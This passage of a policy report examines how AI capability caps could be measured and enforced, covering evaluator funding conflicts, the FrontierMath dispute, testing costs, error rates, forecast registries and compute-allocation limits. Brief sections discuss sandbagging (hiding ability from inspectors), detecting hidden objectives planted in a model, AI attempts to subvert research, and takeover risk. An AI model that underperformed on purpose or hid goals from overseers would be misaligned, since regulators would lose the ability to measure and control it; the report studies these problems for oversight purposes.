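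METR still uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies it tests, for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, and doesn't publish their value. The main defence of this arrangement is that METR would otherwise have to spend its donors' money buying tokens from those same companies. Tokens also can't pay salaries, and a company gains little by offering them to a group that will publish a bad result anyway. But a company can withdraw them, and METR would then have to find the money or do less research. Barnes herself named free access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. Publishing the value of the tokens would make the dependence easier to judge, and keeping a reserve large enough to replace them for a year would make it less serious.

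Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, by contrast charges for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid a fair market price, as they are in established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

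These rules deal with the most blatant conflicts of interest, but evaluators still have an incentive to keep their customers, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Contracts may also restrict what an evaluator publishes. FAR.AI, which also does paid consulting, says in *We are committed to transparency* that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, though it will not sign anything that limits what it can say about public ones. METR gives up such fees, so it can press harder for the right to publish.

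A government could reduce both problems by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluator itself. The US Food and Drug Administration already charges companies to review their drug applications. Halden would pay for its own test but could not switch to another evaluator after a bad result.

### Epoch AI's company money and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI accepts money from the companies whose models it measures. Its list of collaborations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office and investment firms. The list doesn't give amounts and may omit work worth less than $30,000.

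OpenAI paid for the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025, critics on the forum LessWrong complained about the secrecy and OpenAI's access to the test.

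Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results itself.

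No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but trust suffered because outsiders could not tell whether access to the answers had improved its score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have gotten its higher score by using more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show cheating. Epoch was still willing to publish an unflattering result about a company that had paid it.

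Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also seeks partners that will give it full editorial independence, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidize companies. It has continued to work with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. Some of the benchmark's later funding came from Coefficient Giving, which paid $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences, which funded a pilot of a new set of unsolved problems. The answers to these problems can't be leaked because nobody knows them yet, so the new set also reduces the need to trust the sponsor.

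Disclosure would not be enough for a test that enforces a capability cap, because a sponsor that owned the questions could still train its model to fail them.

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks Google's models. This is less worrying than the funding of FrontierMath because Epoch publishes the index's formula and most of the scores come from benchmarks that other people run, so a critic can recalculate the index and look for favouritism. With FrontierMath, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private problems.

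Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but a regulator who used Epoch's index to restrict a listed company would have to explain why the index's publisher might own shares in that company or its competitors. Epoch could easily avoid this problem by selling the shares.

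### Dependence on a few philanthropists

Epoch's independence from companies depends heavily on one funder. Epoch lists amounts for roughly $50 million in grants since 2022, and about $47.8 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These figures leave out small donations and contract income. METR has a wider range of large donors, and it argues in *Why donate?* that this keeps its evaluations independent.

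*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, gave $60 million in 2025. If Coefficient Giving changed its strategy, a research group that depends on it could close unless another donor replaced the funding.

A company facing a ban would instead complain that people who already believed AI was dangerous had paid for the measurement. Epoch's best answer is that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies and that its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good. Most of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch was general support, which lets Epoch choose its own projects. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares on a restricted list and generally encourages people who might join a board to act as observers instead. These policies limit personal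 gain but can't make a funder neutral about which questions deserve money.

Philanthropy is also hard to separate from the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025, was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, according to the bulletin's forecast, after giving nothing in 2025. Evaluators who refuse company money will have to decide whether the foundation's grants count as company money.

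### The cost of longer tasks

Timing skilled people is the most expensive part of measuring a time horizon. METR's original study used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR needed about two attempts for each usable completion time.

Suppose METR wanted completion times from two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks, and paid $100 an hour. If half the attempts failed, and failures took as long as successes, it would have to pay for 200 attempts.

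| Length of each task | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,600 | $160,000 |
| 32 hours | 6,400 | $640,000 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 32,000 | $3.2 million |
| 1,000 hours (half a working year) | 200,000 | $20 million |

The figure in the last row exceeds METR's entire income for 2024. At the current pace of progress, the cost of timing people on tasks at the frontier would grow about tenfold a year. More money wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a 1,000-hour task takes a person half a year, and the best models' horizon would roughly triple in that time.

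*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Anyone who wants to compare an agent's reliability with a person's would need to pay people enough to keep working when a task becomes tedious.

Running the agents usually costs far less than paying people to do the same tasks. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting* estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. For a 32-hour task at $100 an hour, that is $96. Six runs on each of 50 such tasks would cost about $29,000 per model, which METR could pay without free tokens. But costs can rise steeply near the limit of what a model can do. By another estimate, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on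 two-hour tasks. If agents cost as much as people, the same 300 runs would cost $960,000.

High reliability is also expensive to measure because it takes many more tasks, which is why METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. A model would have to pass about 300 different tasks without failing any before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. That is more tasks than METR's January suite contains, and they would all have to be of similar length. Under the same assumptions, timing people on 300 one-hour tasks would cost $120,000, and timing them on 300 32-hour tasks would cost $3.8 million. An employer who wants to know whether an AI can be trusted with a week's work would need something close to the test with 32-hour tasks.

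In July 2026, METR (2026) described a way to get more from each hour of human work. The method represents each agent and each person by a curve, s(x), the score reached after spending x dollars. Suppose an agent makes a program 30% faster for $50, while a person paid the same amount has only begun to read the code. For $2,000, both achieve 60%, and for $5,000, the agent reaches 65% and the person 90%. Above $2,000, the person achieves more for the same money. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for its measure of when agents become more expensive than people (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*).

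Testers can score a person's work at several points during one attempt, so even an unfinished attempt provides useful data. The method still requires people to work for long periods, on tasks where partial progress earns a meaningful score. METR also warns that many comparisons with people will stop being useful as models become very good.

METR and Epoch took a different approach with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Testers can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, so they don't need an expert to grade it. This method makes very long tests affordable, but only for work where a finished answer already exists. METR reported in June that agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks estimated to take people weeks.

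Tight budgets favour tests that a computer can score and that don't require timing more people on the tasks. The first measurements to become unaffordable are timing people on month-long projects, testing whether AI is highly reliable on long tasks, and having experts grade open-ended research. A law against AI that can do research without people would need all three.

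## Which research tasks no organization has taken on

Money alone would not complete the science, because no organization is responsible for some of the necessary work. A task is unowned unless an organization has publicly taken responsibility for it and has the staff and access to do it. Publishing one good paper on a task doesn't make a research group its owner, and a law doesn't make an office the owner if it grants powers but provides no test to apply.

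Six tasks seem to fit this definition. The clearest is tying a score to a level of danger, which the nonprofit SaferAI has come closest to doing. The other five are less certain because NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, the auditing institute AVERI and the European standards bodies work on related problems and may have taken on parts of them.

| Task | Nearest work | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tying a score to a level of danger | SaferAI's risk models | Data on real harm, and a link to any general scale |
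| Stating error rates for a threshold decision | Intervals from Epoch AI and METR | A rule for acting on them, and its rate of wrong decisions |
| Registering capability predictions before training | OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 | An outside registry that covers several companies |
| Measuring models whose developers gain from low scores | AISI's experiments with sandbagging | An estimate of how much ability a developer could hide |
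| Giving a general level to unreleased models and teams of agents | Anthropic's internal index | The same tests at every company, and an allowance for team size |
| Keeping shared secret tests and ruling on compliance | AISI's private tests, the EU AI Office's powers | A neutral body that has both |

### From a score to a level of danger

Companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that capability scores are only proxies for hazard, because they leave out how attackers behave and where people use the model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's attempt to supply the missing step. For each type of attack, they estimate

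expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Experts first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then look at the hardest benchmark tasks a model can solve and estimate how much better attackers would do with that model. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges to show how much the total could vary.

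Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If experts think Halden's model would raise the success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to $500 million. If the model also doubled the number of groups able to try, it would be $1 billion. A parliament willing to tolerate $500 million could then set the limit at the benchmark score that corresponds to that amount. Murray and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

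Aviation regulators can check their estimates against crash records, but there is very little data on harm attributable to AI. SaferAI therefore relies on expert judgment for the numbers that matter most. Estimates of biological risk can at least start from the lack of biological attacks in recent years, which puts an upper bound on the risk so far.

The method also needs suitable tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies it to hacking, rejected most of the available benchmarks, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI grade the answers. That left Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers use the hardest task a model has solved as a proxy for its ability, so they cannot distinguish between models that have solved every task, which are the models a cap would concern.

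SaferAI has gone further than anyone else described so far, but it has tested the method mainly on hacking and works one attack scenario at a time. Tying a score on Epoch AI's index to danger would require scenarios for every serious harm a generally capable model could cause, including harms nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method covers gradual harms, such as job losses.

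### The error rates of a cap

Legislators also need to know how often a rule would lead to the wrong decision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. Epoch AI and METR do publish intervals, but an official needs more than an interval to decide what to do.

Suppose the cap is 170, and testers estimate Halden's model at 168 with a standard error of 2. The cap is one standard error above the estimate. If errors follow a bell curve and the testers know nothing else about the model, there is about a 16% chance that the model's true level is above the cap.

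Officials can respond by moving the trigger, the estimate at which they act, without changing the cap. The table shows the effect on two models, one truly two points above the cap and one truly two points below it.

| Trigger | Chance of missing the model at 172 | Chance of stopping the model at 168 |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 168 | 2% | 50% |
| 170 | 16% | 16% |
| 172 | 50% | 2% |
| 174 | 84% | 0.1% |

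A lower trigger catches more violations but also stops more legal models, so the right trigger depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed violation is r times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 / (1 + r). With r = 1 they act at 50%, which puts the trigger at 170. With r = 10 they act at about 9%, which lowers the trigger to 167.3, so they would stop Halden's model. With r = 100 the trigger is about 165.3. The choice of r is political, and statisticians can only show parliament the consequences of each value.

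Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. With a standard error of 1 and a trigger of 170, officials would miss the model at 172 about 2% of the time and stop the model at 168 just as often. But halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent tasks.

The results also depend on which models companies submit. If nine models are truly at 168 and one is at 172, a trigger of 170 would on average stop 1.4 legal models and 0.8 illegal ones. More than 60% of the models it stopped would be legal, and their developers would probably sue.

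Retests need a rule as well. If Halden could take five versions of the test, each with new tasks, and submit its lowest score, a model with a true score of 172 would have a 58% chance of scoring below 170 at least once. Poor elicitation also matters. If it had made the estimate of 168 three points too low, the chance of a violation would be 69% instead of 16%.

A regulator would have to publish such calculations for its own test and then check them against experience. The related paper *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates benchmarks by how likely they are to mislead their users and how serious the consequences would be, and gives credit to benchmark authors who have guarded against particular failures. These ratings would help a regulator choose a test, but the regulator still wouldn't know how often using it would lead to banning a legal model.

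### Putting forecasts on record

Officials who license training need to know how good an applicant's forecasts usually are. OpenAI published its predictions for GPT-4, but Anthropic has not published the details of the forecasts that METR saw.

A registry could collect companies' forecasts before each large training run, with a 90% interval for the model's score on an agreed set of tests. An outside evaluator would then test the finished model. If only 60% of results fell inside the intervals, officials would know to treat the intervals as much wider than the companies claimed.

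A registry could also expose bias. Under a cap, Halden would want to forecast low. If its forecasts were honest, there would be only about a 1% chance that at least nine of its next ten models would beat them. But a company that trains two frontier models a year would take five years to produce ten results. Testing each model on ten benchmarks wouldn't speed this up much, because the forecast errors for one model tend to go in the same direction. The registry would therefore have to pool results from several companies and include their smaller training runs.

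The EU AI Office seems the most natural organization to collect and check developers' forecasts, since companies already notify it of large training runs and may include forecasts when they do. It would need to ask every developer for forecasts, set a common format and publish how accurate they were.

### When a developer wants a low score

Researchers know much more about preventing models from inflating their scores than about preventing developers from deliberately lowering them. Pretraining loss is an extreme case. Kaplan thinks a company could avoid a limit based on it by making its loss worse at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

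AISI's work on detecting sandbagging doesn't measure how many points a determined developer could hide from a regulator. To measure this, one team could train a model that truly scores 172 to score 165, and another team, with the access inspectors would have, could try to restore the lost ability. If the second team got the score up to only 169, a developer could hide at least three points from inspectors, and the cap could include a margin for this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar experiment, in which one team put a hidden objective into a language model and others tried to detect it.

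Once a model is released, inspectors could also compare its official score with what paying customers achieve. Halden wants its model to do well for customers, so it would be suspicious if the model regularly completed work far above its official level.

### Unreleased models and teams of agents

The most capable models may be ones that only a developer's staff can use. Anthropic scores its own on an internal index, but a law that covers several companies would need inspectors who could run the same tests on every company's models before release, with the same tools and budget.

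Companies also run agents in teams, and one agent's score doesn't measure what a team can do. Suppose Halden's model scores 165 on its own, below a cap of 170. If every tenfold increase in the number of cooperating agents added two points, a team of 1,000 would perform at 171. The two-point gain is hypothetical, and neither Epoch's formula nor METR's includes the number of agents. A law would have to state the team size at which officials test a model or limit how many copies a company may run together.

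Choosing the team size would be difficult. A thousand agents may be far better than one at searching for a software flaw, because they can look in a thousand places at once, but hardly better at a task where each step depends on the last. A single allowance would therefore be wrong for most kinds of work.

### A neutral keeper of secret tests

No neutral party has volunteered to hold the shared test set that Larsen and colleagues assume for a limit on pretraining loss, or a similar one for general capability. The EU AI Office has legal powers but no test of general capability, and AISI, which has private tests, cannot ban a model.

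Keeping a test secret is expensive because the test becomes less secret each time someone uses it. If the model runs on Halden's computers, Halden can record the questions. The keeper would need either a copy of the model on its own secure computers or new questions for each test. Suppose it wrote 200 new eight-hour tasks for each test and had people complete each task twice. If it paid them $100 an hour and half their attempts failed, timing them would cost $640,000 per test. For two models a year from each of six companies, the total would be $7.7 million a year, almost as much as METR spent in all of 2024.

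The keeper would also have to explain its decisions to a company that has never seen the questions. A court would want a way to check those decisions, such as a separate panel with access to the test. The people who wrote the test should not hear appeals, because they have an interest in defending it.

### Missing data on AI research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and listed the work remaining on each. They found that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering, with little on choosing research ideas, and that it was unclear how far high scores translate into faster research. There was even less data on the consequences of automation, such as whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, or how often its mistakes get past human reviewers.

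The table gives six of the 14 metrics. Sensitivity is Chan and colleagues' estimate of how reluctant a company would be to share the figure.

| Metric | What remained to be done in March 2026 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Write more tests of choosing ideas and of safety research | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Build tracking software and protect privacy | Low to moderate |
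| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Define the decisions and survey staff about each one | High |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Label that work and analyse it regularly | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Define an incident and build ways to detect it | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute among activities | Build systems to classify compute use | High |

Counting defects has become more urgent since then. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company that tracked these defects might find one before a model learned from it.

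None of the metrics is enough alone. The share of research spending that goes on compute is one of the easiest to calculate, and it should rise as AI takes over work from people. If Halden spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on staff and everything else, the share is 80%. If chip prices doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 89% without any more automation. Companies may also define spending categories differently, so a regulator could not compare their figures without a common standard.

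Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues add that the metrics may give little warning, because research could be almost fully automated and still depend on people to choose its direction. Automating that last step might then greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies collect the data, that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals, and that outside groups make estimates from public sources and write surveys. Anthropic has since published figures on several of these subjects, but no government or outside group has comparable data from every frontier company.

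### Limiting research compute instead

The strongest objection to this list is that pacing may not need a capability scale. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. An inspector would then need to know what each chip was doing, but not how capable the resulting models were. Many of the tasks in the first table would no longer have to be done before the law could work.

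Such a cap requires a definition of capability research, which was among the things Chan and colleagues had found missing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offered one in November. They argue that a definition must meet three conditions. Cutting the compute spent on the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. This should remain true when companies relabel or adjust their work to avoid the limit. Experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

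Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and to serve customers, whose access spreads knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

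Larsen and Dean describe an enforcement system in which a company would log every computing job with details such as its owner, chips, time, code and data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to improving capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%.

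The company would also publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If disguised capability research used 5% of the compute that went to all such uncounted projects, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one disguised project. If it used 1%, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognize the disguised project from its description.

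### What a compute limit costs

A compute limit would restrict some safety work, because doubtful cases count as capability research. For example, a study of how models reason might also help Halden train better ones. The limit could also miss some capability research, because it treats small jobs as negligible and a small experiment can produce a valuable idea. Westover and Sheffield's approach is still reasonable if companies need large experiments to find out whether such ideas work at scale.

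The audit has a margin of error too. Larsen and Dean say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than a 15% cap allows. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could also hide chips from the auditor or do research with another company's public model.

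A cap on the share of compute also loosens as a company grows. If Halden's total compute tripled in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 45% of the old one. Officials could cap the amount instead, but better algorithms would still let Halden achieve more with the same amount.

Officials would then need to measure capability to know whether AI progress had slowed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over. Without measuring capability, nobody could tell whether the delay was one year or two months. Lifland, who favours this kind of limit, writes that capability measurements are required for some pacing proposals and highly desirable for all of them.

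Officials can start a compute limit without a capability scale, because auditors can count chip hours long before researchers agree on what a capability score of 170 means. That is a strong reason to prefer a compute limit as a first step, even though officials would have trouble adjusting it or deciding when to lift it without such a scale.

### Leicht's comparison of ways to pace

Leicht distinguishes three ways of pacing and thinks a lasting policy would combine them in sequence. The table's last column shows what each would require from measurement.

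| Way to pace | How it works | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input limits | Companies put fewer resources, such as compute, into AI development | Resources and what companies use them for |
| Safety gates | Companies must meet safety standards before developing further | Danger and the quality of safeguards |
| Speed limits | Companies may make only so much progress at a time | Capability, on a scale with equal steps |

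Leicht writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but seem fairly easy to game. They can also go out of date. Pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but developers now rely much more on other methods.

A speed limit measured in days doesn't need equal steps. Amodei uses the term for a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Days are easy to count, but someone must decide which models are new and capable enough to require a wait. Otherwise Halden could avoid the wait by calling its next model a minor update.

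*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers two rules on which models a company may use for AI research. A lag allows only models of a certain age, and a freeze bars any model above a chosen capability level. According to the post, research compute caps are about as good as these rules or slightly better, and ideally a cap would be combined with one of them, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits. A lag can be applied using dates alone, but a freeze is a capability cap on the models that do research, so it raises the same problems of error, hidden ability and unreleased models.

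### Why the gaps persist

The organizations best placed to do this work often have the least reason to do it. AI companies have the data, but the limit would apply to them. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and note that they may leave out weak ones. Evaluators depend on those companies for access. Researchers can publish a new benchmark once and move on, while a registry or a secret test needs staff every year.

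Secrecy makes this worse, because companies often guard most closely the figures that would help a regulator most. Chan and colleagues rate both the division of compute and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive. Filing a forecast before training would reveal a company's plans to competitors. Confidential reporting to a government would solve much of this, but the government would need both staff who could understand the reports and computers secure enough to store them.

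Funding is also an obstacle. A philanthropist can pay for a pilot project, but a body that rules on compliance would need steady funding from someone with no stake in its rulings.

Many influential people also doubt that a cap is desirable. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. Someone with these views has good reason to fund measures of the speed and risk of AI development, but less reason to fund a test for enforcing a fixed cap.

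The public seems more worried about speed. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. But the question did not cover any particular limit or what people would give up for one.

Leicht's warning about flawed pacing also gives readers who dislike regulation a reason to support better pacing tools. Frightened politicians may shut down a company or ban all new models, and better tools would protect the industry from such a harsh response. The argument is plausible, but it may not persuade a company that expects politicians to do nothing.

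These doubts reinforce each other. Legislators hesitate to pass a cap that nobody can enforce, and nobody builds the means of enforcement until there is a law. Organizations could still take on some of the tasks for other reasons. Insurers could use better estimates of the damage a model might do, and companies could use a record of past forecasts to plan their own training. But a judge of compliance would have nothing to do until a legislature or a group of companies adopted a limit.
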